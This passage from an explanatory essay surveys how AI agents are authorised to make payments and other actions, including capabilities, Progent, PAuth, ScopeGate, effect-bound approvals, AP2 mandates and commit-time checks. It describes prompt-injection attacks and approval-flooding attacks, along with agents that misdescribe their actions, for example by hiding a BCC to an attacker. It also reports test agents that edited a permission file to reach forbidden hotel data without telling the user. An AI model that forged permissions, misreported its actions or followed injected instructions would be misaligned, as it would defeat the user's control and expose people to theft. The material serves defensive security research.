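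Miller and colleagues argue that an owner can take a capability back, which critics used to deny. The owner hands out a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes requests along until the owner tells it to stop. Stopping it also cuts off anyone the recipient shared the reference with. A user could therefore cut off the invoice job and any helper agents it had given its payment capability to.

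Miller and colleagues claim only that one common kind of confused deputy, where someone names a resource they aren't supposed to access, "simply cannot occur" when names and rights are inseparable. They also warn that a program must remember what each of its rights is for. They compare rights to keys, and say that a program that tries every key until a door opens can still become confused.

### A deputy that capabilities don't protect

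*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities don't prevent every confused-deputy attack. Its definition of a safe program compares what an attacker can do through the deputy with what the attacker could do alone.

In simplified notation, let $H_c(r)$ be the final content of a location $r$ after both the attacker's code $c$ and the deputy have run. Let $K_c(r)$ be its final content if the attacker's code runs alone. The deputy is safe if, for every $c$ and every location $r$ that the attacker wants to change,

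$$\big(\forall c'\; H_{c'}(r)=H_c(r)\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \big(\exists c''\; K_{c''}(r)=H_c(r)\big).$$

The condition on the left means that $r$ ends up the same whatever code the attacker chooses. The condition on the right means that the attacker could have put the same content there without the deputy. If neither holds, the attacker has used the deputy to do something they couldn't do themselves. The overwritten billing file fails both conditions, because the customer influenced its contents but had no right to write to it.

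Capabilities prevent that attack, but they don't prevent one on a much smaller program. Suppose the deputy may write to $r$, while the attacker may write only to another location, $s$. The deputy runs a single instruction:

$$r := \text{contents of } s$$

If the attacker puts 42 in $s$, then $r$ becomes 42, and if they put 41 there, $r$ becomes 41. The attacker therefore controls $r$ without having the right to write to it. A capability system allows this because the deputy already has the reference to $r$ and the attacker supplies only a number. Rajani and colleagues suggest that this could represent a web server that passes an attacker's input into a protected database.

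They prove that capabilities are enough if neither the deputy's code nor its starting memory contains a reference to anything the attacker wants but can't write to. They admit that such restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes". A deputy that pays bills, for example, needs the right to pay them.

This result is compatible with Miller and colleagues' careful claim, since the attacker in the small program doesn't name a forbidden resource. But it refutes the broader idea that capabilities eliminate confused deputies.

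Rajani and colleagues then tried tracking where values come from. Each value carries a label for the least trusted party whose data went into it, and the system does not write a value with a low label to a protected location. The simpler version tracks values only as the program copies them. The full version also tracks influence through the program's decisions, such as when an attacker's yes or no determines which of two fixed numbers the deputy writes.

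| What the attacker does | Access lists | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a protected file as the output file | Allow it | Block it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Supplies a value that the deputy copies | Allow it | Allow it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Influences which fixed value the deputy writes | Allow it | Allow it | Allows it | Blocks it |

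Full tracking prevents every attack that fits the definition, but it takes more work while the program runs and can stop harmless programs. It also needs exceptions, because Tymshare's customers were supposed to influence their own bills, for instance by compiling longer programs. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer endorse a step where the deputy acts on outside data deliberately, and the definition then ignores that step. Endorsement deals with the problem in *Proof-of-Continuity*, whose four conditions couldn't distinguish an attack from the compiler's normal work, but only if the programmer endorses the right steps.

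### Two payment capabilities for the invoice job

On 1 June, the user could give the invoice job either of two payment capabilities. One lets the job pay only the accounts that the approved suppliers had on that day. The other lets it pay any account, up to 500 euros.

The capability for listed accounts prevents the theft of 15 June. The stranger's email supplies an account number, but the agent has no right to pay that account and the stranger can't grant that right. A forged invoice could still make the agent pay 420 euros to an approved supplier that is owed nothing. That would be a nuisance, but the user would know the company and could ask for a refund.

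The 500-euro capability doesn't prevent the theft, because it lets the agent pay any account. The agent copies the stranger's account number into the payment order, just as the small program copies $s$ into $r$. The capability is genuine and the amount is under the limit, so the payment goes through. The limit only caps the loss from each payment.

Tracking could also stop the theft. The new account number would carry a label showing it came from an outsider, and the payment tool would reject it as a destination. But the amount on a legitimate invoice also comes from an outsider, so the user would have to endorse the amount but not the account number. Rajani and colleagues endorse whole steps of a program, so the software would need to fill in the two fields in separate steps.

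Language models make tracking harder. In the small programming language that Rajani and colleagues studied, every copy is a visible instruction. A cautious system has to assume that anything a model writes after reading the stranger's email could depend on that email. It would then have to treat even a correct account number as suspect if the model had typed it. It would be simpler for the payment software to get the number directly from the supplier list.

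### Taking the choice away from the model

In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with hotel management software. They call an agent a stochastic deputy if it has more authority than a request needs, can make different choices given the same input, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing can show that such a deputy rarely chooses badly, but not that it never will. They conclude that security shouldn't depend on the model's judgement.

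A person who manages several hotels may have one login for all of them. The agent's tool usually asks for a hotel number and checks that the user may see that hotel. An attacker who misleads the agent can therefore reach every hotel on the login. Baig and colleagues removed the hotel number from the tool. The server instead uses the login to determine which data to return, so the agent can't ask for another hotel.

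The comparison of the designs covered 373 trials with eight model configurations. The test user could access three hotels and was working on one. With the usual tool, a request to compare hotels led the agents to ask for another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned it every time. It's debatable whether these were failures, because the user had the right to see that hotel and the request appeared in the user's own message. An instruction hidden in a guest's record is a clearer test. It succeeded in 9 of 66 trials, all with Gemini.

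Without the hotel number, the tool never accepted a request for another hotel. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the comparison request, the agent got the data anyway. The test setup stored the permitted hotel in an ordinary file, and these agents used a command line to edit the file or create a new one. None of them told the user. Because the agents could forge the permission, it wasn't a capability. The real system puts the permitted hotels in a cryptographically signed login, and its server rejected every altered login that Baig and colleagues tried.

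They also tested keeping the hotel number and telling the agents never to retrieve another hotel's data. No agent did so in 33 trials of the comparison request, though only Claude and newer GPT models were tested. The instruction did as well as the redesigned tool, but it worked only as long as the models obeyed it.

As built, the redesign restricts an agent to the hotels its user is allowed to see, but not necessarily to the one the user is working on. It was also slow. A typical database query covering three hotels took 452 milliseconds instead of 65, and one covering 15 or more took about ten seconds. Baig and colleagues attribute most of this to a missing database index, but they couldn't test the fix.

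For the invoice job, a similar payment tool would take a supplier and an amount but no account number. The software would look up the account in the user's list. The agent must not be able to edit that list, or the stranger could trick it by email into changing the entry before paying.

Agent developers sometimes use the word capability for something weaker. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) uses it for the tools an agent can call, as distinct from permission to make a particular call with particular values. Giving an agent a refund tool doesn't settle who should get a refund or how much. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All let developers choose the agent's tools, but none checked by default whether the values in each call were authorised.

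Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, applies these rules before a call runs:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as account numbers, must be on their own lists.
3. Any amount of money must be a valid number within a limit.
4. A tool that changes something may need an identifier that helps prevent the same action from happening twice.
5. If any check fails or causes an error, the call doesn't run.

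In a test similar to the invoice theft, a compromised model tried to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change, while ScopeGate blocked it because the account wasn't on the list. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that could adapt to its refusals. It allowed all 10 harmless calls in another test, but that is too few to show how often it would block harmless calls in practice. An earlier version of ScopeGate let through an amount that wasn't a number, so even a simple checker can contain mistakes.

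### Deriving the limits from the task

Somebody still has to write the lists. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model must not help write them, because an attack that corrupts the agent's request could also corrupt the rule for judging it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) follows the same principle, with researchers listing the permitted actions and resources for each task. That is practical for an experiment, but few users would write such rules for every request. Progent and PAuth instead use a model to derive limits from the user's own words.

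Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values. The model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it sees any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules allow and $A(P')$ is the set under the proposed rules, a change takes effect automatically only when

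$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

In Progent, an automated logic solver checks whether a change in permissions would allow any new call, so the decision doesn't depend on the model. Any change that would do so needs approval. For example, once the agent finds out the user's Slack name, Progent can automatically limit messages to that name. If an email then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, permission to forward it would count as an expansion and need approval.

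Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a common test of attacks on agents, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another test. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates show that the model wrote good rules but don't measure how much the approval step helps. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

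*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct rules and that hostile text could lead the model to loosen them. Requiring the user to approve looser rules defends against this, but it's less useful for a scheduled job, which at 08:00 must either wait for the user or do without the extra permission.

Narrowing the rules can also help an attacker. Suppose the first rules for the invoice job allow payments to any account up to 500 euros. If the agent reads the stranger's email, the model might narrow the rules to allow payments only to the stranger's account. Progent would accept this change automatically because it allows fewer payments. If the rules already listed the suppliers' accounts, adding the stranger's account would need approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that need only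 the permissions the task requires.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with OAuth, the standard way to give one service access to another. OAuth can permit an agent to make transfers, but it usually doesn't record the amount or recipient the user had in mind. A limit of 500 dollars doesn't solve this, because a user who asks an agent to pay 100 dollars hasn't agreed to 499. A fixed limit also can't express a request to pay a quarter of a credit card balance.

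Their system, PAuth, has each service work out which calls the user's request requires. In their example, a user asks the agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the request, which goes to both banks.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software uses this to work out which calls the bank should expect.
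3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars with a signature, so the agent can't alter the figure.
4. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and passes on Citi's signed answer. Chase calculates that a quarter is 300 dollars and pays Citi.

If the agent asks for 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first. In tests with fully specified requests, all 100 tasks ran without a question, and all 634 calls that departed from a task triggered one. With the requests' original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question. The other requests did not specify something, such as which Slack channels were "necessary" for a new colleague.

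Translating a request cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task on average, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own translation. The services also see the text of the request, so a bank may learn about parts of the task that don't involve it. PAuth relies on the banks' models to translate correctly and on the user to check every request before signing it.

PAuth would probably stop the invoice theft, but it would interrupt the legitimate job too. When a value depends on a model's interpretation of a document, PAuth uses a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the bank has to ask the user. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up such values beforehand and add them to the request. The agent can't do this on 1 June for an invoice that arrives two weeks later. If the account number came from the bank's saved payees and the amount from an invoicing service that signed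 its responses, the job could run without questions and the stranger's email would have no effect on the payment.

### Does narrow authority make an agent useless?

One objection to all these designs is that an agent with such limited authority isn't worth having, because people want agents to handle things they couldn't specify beforehand. The test results are somewhat encouraging. Progent's agents completed about as many tasks as unrestricted ones, and most PAuth tasks ran without a question to the user, even when the user's wording was loose. But these were mostly short tasks with clear goals, and Sharma and colleagues say their tasks suited the system. Neither result shows how well narrow limits would work for a job that runs every week for a year.

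An invoice agent that can pay only listed accounts can still read any email, match invoices to orders, spot duplicates, write to suppliers with questions, and decide how much to pay and when. An honest supplier that changes banks has to wait for payment until the user confirms the new account. Most suppliers don't change banks often, so this delay seems a minor drawback compared with the theft it prevents.

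For the issue-tracker job, nobody can list the right label for every future bug, but a wrong label does little harm and is easy to change. The team can let the agent choose labels freely and limit it to one repository and one Slack channel.

The objection is much stronger when an agent needs freedom to take the same actions that could do serious damage. For example, a company that wants an agent to repair its servers overnight can't predict which commands a repair will need, and some of them could delete customers' data. Rules strict enough to prevent that would probably prevent many repairs too, so the company has to decide which repairs can wait until someone is awake.

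## Can consent be tied to an exact action that is not yet known?

Even a narrow capability allows many possible payments. The strictest alternative is an approval for a single payment, with its exact amount and account. Software already supports this well when the payment is known at the time the person approves it.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects the user only if an agent under an attacker's control cannot produce it and it is tied to the exact action that runs. They built a system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), to meet both conditions with a technique they call effect binding.

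### Binding an approval to one payment

Suppose the user is at their desk on 15 June, and the agent wants to pay 420 euros into the supplier's usual account. ASU puts a gateway, a program on a separate machine, between the agent and the payment service. The approval then works as follows:

1. The agent sends the payment call to the gateway, which rewrites it in one standard form, called a descriptor. This contains the tool, the account number, the amount, the currency and other details of the call.
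2. The gateway stores the descriptor and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the descriptor changes.
3. The gateway draws an approval card from the descriptor, and the user opens it on their phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the digest and a number for this particular request. It signs with a passkey, a secret key that the agent can't reach.
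5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the payment it stored in step 2.

Let $\Delta$ be the descriptor with the supplier's account, $\Delta'$ the same descriptor with a thief's account, and $H$ the function that computes the digest. If the agent sends back the altered payment after the user has approved the original, the gateway finds that

$$H(\Delta') \neq H(\Delta)$$

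and runs nothing. A change of one cent would also break the match.

But a match doesn't mean that the account belongs to the supplier. If the agent reads the stranger's email before it makes the request, the card shows the thief's account, and by approving it the user agrees to pay that account. ASU flags a recipient the user has never paid, which gives the user a reason to call the supplier.

European payment law has a similar rule called dynamic linking. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the code that authorises a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. ASU extends this to every argument of a call. That adds little for a simple bank transfer but matters more for an email, where the subject, the text and any extra recipients can all do harm. In one simulation, 20% of attacks succeeded when the approver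 saw only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when they saw the full card.

### Tests of the card and the binding

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials. Some of the attacks changed a call after approval, reused an old approval or applied a standing approval to a new recipient. These always succeeded when the approval covered only a run or session, and never succeeded against ASU. Because ASU is designed to block these attacks, the trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

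In a test where the agent lied about what it was doing, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approver saw only the agent's description, and 3% when the approver saw ASU's card. The approver was a program that compared the card with the task perfectly, so a person would probably do worse. The card made no difference to a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation and left the card, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 5%.

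They also used 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, and refused it when they saw the card. The models caught 30% of all attacks from the descriptions and 98% from the cards. When shown the cards, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

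The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted card on the agent's own computer. But no test gave the attacker control of that computer's display, which is the main situation where a separate device should help.

The researchers then examined ten runtimes, the software that developers use to run agents. They tested nine and reviewed OpenClaw's code without running it. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could test, three passed, one passed in part and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for example, use whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. Kumar had reported this problem in Agno up to version 3.0.9, and the researchers still found it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

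Five mechanisms could let someone use the same approval twice by restoring an earlier saved state. A scheduler that restarts failed runs from saved state could reuse an approval this way even without an attacker, for instance by paying an invoice again after a crash.

Binding approval to an action's arguments wasn't enough in the software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The kit protected the arguments from changes, but its approval form showed whatever text the tool's server supplied. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and both payments went through once approved.

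### Approval Token and the limits of checking a call

ASU's strictest mode needs a complete call to sign. Approval Token, a prototype by Wang, also works with standing rules. It combines seven fields with a secret key $k$:

$$token = H_k(principal,\ agent,\ session,\ tool,\ H(arguments),\ scope,\ expiry).$$

Here $H_k$ is a digest that only someone with the key can compute. If the person approved a pattern, the pattern's text replaces the arguments. Before each call, a checker looks for a pattern that covers the call and then for an unexpired token that matches the call's other details. If it finds no such token, it blocks the call.

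To test the token, Wang replayed the calls from 118 earlier runs of Claude Code through the checker. The runs covered all six classes of mismatch but not the false "cat" program.

| Class | Mismatches without the token | Mismatches with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated agent | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Scope | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Arguments | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
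| Tool (a different tool) | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| What the person was shown | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token eliminated the delegation mismatches because a helper agent's identity differs from the main agent's. In the session test, Wang gave the token an invented earlier session, so the test showed that the checker detects a different session but did not include a real approval carried over from one. The checker also blocked the action in all six live runs of these two tests, but none finished its task.

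That is a serious drawback for a scheduler, because a token tied to the session of 1 June would block the invoice job on its first Monday. A scheduler would have to tie the token to the job instead.

The scope and argument mismatches show a limit that no choice of fields can remove. Suppose two computers run the same approved commit command, but only one has the hook that adds every changed file. The call $c$ is the same on both, but its effects, $E(c,\sigma_1)$ and $E(c,\sigma_2)$, differ because the machines are in different states, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. A checker that receives only $c$ must return the same result for both, so it either allows the unwanted files on one or blocks a harmless commit on the other.

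The token stopped an argument mismatch in only one run. The model had added a status check to the approved command, so the text no longer matched exactly and the checker refused it.

Effect binding has the same limit, because ASU builds its descriptor from the call rather than from its effects. If a hidden setting made the payment service also pay a disputed invoice, the card would still show 420 euros and the signature would be valid, but the service would pay both invoices.

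ASU avoids another weakness of Approval Token, whose prototype keeps its key in a file that the agent's user account can read. An agent that found the file might be able to make its own tokens.

### Three ways to consent before the payment exists

On 1 June, the user can't sign the exact 15 June payment because its details aren't known yet, and a digest of the unfinished payment wouldn't match the digest of the finished one. The user can instead sign a rule with limits, sign a plan for working out the payment, or approve the payment when the job runs.

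A standing rule defines a set of permitted payments, $S$, and the system runs a payment $c$ only if $c \in S$. A rule with a 500-euro ceiling therefore allows a 499-euro payment on a 420-euro invoice. Banks already accept rules like this. According to *Create a payment on a mandate*, a developer guide from the payment company TrueLayer, a payment within the limits of an existing mandate goes through without further authorisation, and one outside them fails.

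ASU's "allow similar" option creates a fairly strict standing rule. The user can leave some free text open, and the amount up to a cap, but never the recipient or account. The rule has an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. It applies to only one session, so it wouldn't carry over to the following Monday's run.

A standing rule can also make a careless approval more harmful. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack that redirected a repeated action to a new recipient. The "allow similar" option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because approving the rule without reading it also approved its later uses. The researchers chose the approvers' error rates themselves, so these figures illustrate the risk but don't estimate how people behave.

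A user can consent to a plan that determines the exact action once the missing information arrives. The user signs a function $f$, and the system runs an action $c$ only if $c=f(x)$, where $x$ is the later information, from a source named in the plan. For example, $f$ could take the amount from an invoice signed by the supplier and pay it into the account already on file. If the invoice is for 420 euros, the plan permits a payment of exactly 420 euros. PAuth works this way but asks the user when a value depends on a model's reading of a document.

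If the user approves a scheduled payment when the task runs, their consent can be tied to that exact payment because its details are now known. But they have to be available to respond, which defeats part of the purpose of scheduling it.

| Method | What the user agrees to on 1 June | What the system can run on 15 June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | Suppliers, a ceiling and other limits | Any payment within the limits | A wrong payment can still fit the limits |
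| Signed plan | How to work out each payment | The payment that the plan produces | The information it uses may be false or unclear |
| Approval at firing time | Only that the agent may prepare payments and ask | The exact payment on the card | The user may be away or may not read the card |

### How the Agent Payments Protocol handles an absent user

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement of the donation to 28 April 2026. Version 0.2 of AP2 added support for purchases made while the user is absent.

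AP2 calls a signed authorisation a mandate. In the terms of AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a closed mandate applies to one particular transaction, while an open mandate sets limits for a transaction that doesn't exist yet. An absent user's purchase works roughly like this, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. While the user is present, the agent drafts open mandates for the purchase and the payment.
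2. The user reviews the limits on a trusted screen and confirms their identity, for instance with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs the mandates and ties them to the agent's own key.
3. Later, the agent puts together a purchase, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, a record of the order.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates with the exact details, links them to the checkout with a digest, and signs them with its key.
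5. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the open mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the purchase, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from controlling the trusted screen and requires ordinary code to carry out the checks. The agent signs the exact payment, while the user consents only to the limits. That makes the user's consent a standing rule, though a detailed mandate can come close to a plan.

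AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set on payments. For the invoice job, the user could name the approved suppliers, cap each payment at 50,000 cents, set a total budget and choose an end date. A payment of 42,000 cents to one of those suppliers would pass, and so would one of 49,900 cents if that was the total at the supplier's checkout.

AP2 would probably stop the theft of 15 June if the supplier used it. The mandate identifies the supplier as a merchant, and the supplier has to sign the checkout, so a bank account number in a stranger's email wouldn't affect where the money went. A stranger couldn't forge an invoice without the supplier's signature. But AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists real-time bank transfers as a planned addition, so a small supplier who emails a PDF with an account number may get no benefit yet.

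AP2 also suits single purchases better than weekly jobs. Its documentation gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. A mandate for repeated payments can set a frequency, but "weekly" requires about a week between payments. If two suppliers send invoices on the same Monday, the user needs a separate mandate for each or one that allows payments on demand. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. For a job with no planned end, that could mean asking the user to renew the mandate every few months.

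A budget also works only if someone keeps a running total. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample code blocked every binding attack they ran. They also found that, unless the developer stored the total, the code allowed two payments that together exceeded the budget. The sample approval card identified the payee by a name the merchant chose, while the code checked a separate identifier, so two payees could look the same to the user.

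Inconsistent units can also cause errors. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50. Software that followed the definition might reject that value or treat it as about one dollar.

When the user knows the exact payment early, AP2 can tie consent to it more tightly than a standing rule would. A closed mandate can have a future payment date, so if the supplier had issued a checkout on 1 June for payment on 15 June, the user could have signed that exact payment two weeks ahead. But the mandate must contain the checkout's digest, so the user can't sign one on 1 June for an invoice that arrives on 14 June.

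AP2 can also fall back on approval at firing time. If the software checking a mandate can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it must refuse, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact purchase. The merchant can also ask for this approval, for instance if the request doesn't name a specific product.

### Will people read the requests?

People who get too many approval requests tend to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. (This Wang is not the creator of Approval Token.) They write that one coding task in Claude Code can trigger dozens of prompts for file changes, shell commands and calls to other services.

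Wang and colleagues argue that no current method gives strong security with little effort from the user. They base this on their own judgement of each method, not on measurements of people using the products. They also found no product that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intention, but Claude Code's auto mode now does something similar.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated fatigue by making an approver more likely to accept a request the more requests it had already seen. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked for approval of every action, and in 62% when it never asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that needed no approval. The ranking of these three policies changed when the researchers assumed different levels of fatigue, so we can't tell from the simulation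 how often an agent should ask. The results do show that asking less often helps only if the agent still asks about the dangerous actions.

An attacker can also create fatigue by making the agent send request after request. None of the seven runtime mechanisms that the researchers could test for this limited such requests. ASU allows one pending request per session and blocks the agent after three refusals, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated person. A job that starts whenever an email arrives may be especially exposed, because a stranger could trigger many runs by sending many emails.

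A language model could answer overnight requests instead of a person, but for the invoice job it would need the supplier list as well as the prompt. The models with the 98% catch rate compared each card with a task that usually stated the correct details. They did worst, at 88%, when an attacker replaced a visible detail with another plausible one. The false account number in the invoice job is also plausible, and the job's prompt doesn't contain the correct number.

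For the invoice job, the agent could pay known accounts under a standing rule and ask the user to approve each new one. With four invoices every Monday, asking about every payment would mean 208 requests a year, while asking only about new accounts might mean one or two. The user would be more likely to read those, but would still have to confirm the new account with the supplier, using a phone number they already had rather than one from the email.

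## Should authority be checked again when the job fires?

Suppose the user approves a supplier's new bank account on Friday, after calling to confirm it. On Sunday the supplier calls back to say its bookkeeper read out the wrong number, and the user withdraws the approval. If Monday's job relies on a copy of Friday's approval, it will still pay the wrong account.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which says that a system must check every access to every object for authority. They were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result when someone's authority changes. A standing rule is also a remembered result, though a scheduler keeps it because nobody will be there to ask when the job fires. The scheduler can still check at that point whether the user's permission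 holds.

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that withdrawing access while someone is using it is awkward. Letting them finish may expose sensitive data, while cutting them off may badly disrupt their work. Similarly, if the user cancels the invoice job after it has paid two of four invoices, the scheduler must either let the job finish or stop it partway.

### How often to check

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes three points at which a system can check authority: when the work starts, each time the agent retrieves data, and before it returns the results. Checking only at the start is simplest, but it misses any changes during the run.

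Many systems rely on login tokens that expire after a set time. If an agent performs $v$ actions a second and its token stays valid for $T$ seconds after someone withdraws its authority, it can perform up to $v \cdot T$ unauthorised actions. At two actions a second with ten minutes left on the token, that is 1,200 actions. Parakhin, whose analysis the paper cites, found that requiring a new check after a fixed number of actions works better, because the limit on unauthorised actions then doesn't depend on the agent's speed. For the invoice job, checking before every payment would be easy, since the job makes only a few payments a week.

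Surapani and colleagues use the term authorization decay for authority that was once valid but becomes stale, excessive or unclear as the work goes on. Expiry dates solve only part of this problem, because a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. They recommend also recording when the person gave approval, how often the agent has used it, and when the system last checked its policy. They warn that asking people to reauthorise too often causes approval fatigue, but an automatic check of stored facts doesn't involve the user unless something has changed.

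*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a design for agents that run on a schedule. The owner signs a long-term delegation that names the agent and sets its widest permissions, its schedule and an end date. The agent can't act on this delegation directly. At the start of each run, the system fetches the owner's current rules and uses the delegation to create a short-lived permission for that run only. If the owner added a rule on 10 June that new accounts need a phone call, the run on 15 June would follow it without anyone editing the job. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results.

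### One complete justification

Even with fresh permission at 08:00, something can change before the agent pays at 08:03. Santos-Grueiro, who collected the 17 approval flaws in agent products, proposes checking at the last moment when the system can still stop the action. This is called commit-time authorization, and it requires a justification with five parts:

| Part | What must be true | Example for the invoice job |
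|---|---|---|
| Grant | An approval is in force and covers this exact action | The user hasn't cancelled the job |
| Premises | The facts that the approval relied on still hold | The supplier's account is the one the user confirmed |
| Dependencies | Any earlier step that had to finish has finished | The goods have been marked as received |
| Binding | The request matches the action that the grant covers | The amount and account match the approved payment |
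| Path | The route the request took is still permitted | Nobody has stopped this run |

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or a path condition if the action doesn't need them, but it must always require a grant and a binding. Each part comes from a service that is trusted under the policy to supply it. The agent can pass on a reference number for a justification, but it can't write or change the evidence.

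All the parts must also belong together. For example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for the change and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the approval still in force? | Yes | No |
| Was it given for the current version of the ticket? | No | Yes |

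A careless checker might test separately whether an approval is in force and whether there is evidence for version 8. Both tests would pass on genuine evidence, but the checker would be combining parts of two invalid approvals, because nobody currently approves the change at version 8.

The mistake is in the order of the logic. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of available justifications, $J$ one of them and $s$ a required part. The correct rule is

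$$\exists J \in \mathcal{C}\;\; \forall s:\; \text{part } s \text{ of } J \text{ is valid},$$

which says that a single justification must have every part. The careless checker uses

$$\forall s\;\; \exists J \in \mathcal{C}:\; \text{part } s \text{ of } J \text{ is valid},$$

which lets each part come from a different justification. To prevent this, Santos-Grueiro has every service include the justification's identifier when it signs a piece of evidence. If approval 4 were still in force, the change could go ahead, because one complete justification is enough even when another is out of date.

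Suppose a user approves paying a supplier's invoices, and a colleague later changes the account number in the supplier list. A manager approves the new entry, then withdraws that approval. A payment service that checks separately for any live approval and for the latest account number would find the user's approval and the new number, and pay an account that nobody currently approves. In Santos-Grueiro's work, an old approval is combined with new details in this way only in constructed cases, so it isn't clear how often this happens in real products.

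### Checking and writing in one step

If the service checks approval a moment before the payment, the user could withdraw it in between. The check therefore has to be atomic with the write, which means the service does both in one indivisible step. A database can do this by locking the relevant records until both are finished.

That is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation:

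1. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for one exact action. The reservation includes an expiry time, a number that allows it to be used only once, and the version of the record that the action will change.
2. The service making the change checks that the reservation hasn't expired or been used, and that the action and version match.
3. In a single step, it marks the reservation as used and makes the change.

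Withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. If the reservation lasts for time $\tau$ and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the correct time, the change can happen up to $\tau + 2\epsilon$ after the approval service issued the reservation. If a user cancels one second after a ten-second reservation is issued, the payment may still go through. Kerberos has a similar weakness once its central server has validated a postdated ticket, although a reservation can expire much sooner than a ticket.

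In one test, the approval and ticket services were separate, and someone withdrew the approval while the ticket stayed the same. Checking the ticket's version let the change through every time. Checking both services beforehand caught approvals already withdrawn but missed any withdrawn after the check. The reservation method blocked the change in both cases and still allowed a change that had a second valid approval.

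CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. The comparison was with a simpler program that used the same reservations, so it doesn't show how much time such a check would add to a system that has none. But even the whole process would be too short to notice in a weekly job.

Unnecessary refusals may be a bigger problem. In one test, 16 workers tried to change the same ticket at once and only one succeeded, because its change gave the ticket a new version and made the other reservations out of date. The same could happen to the invoice job if each payment depended on the exact bank balance, since the first payment would invalidate the rest. In another test, nine harmless changes elsewhere in a service caused nine refusals when the checker used the version of the whole service, and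 none when it used only facts relevant to the action. The policy writer therefore has to choose the premises carefully.

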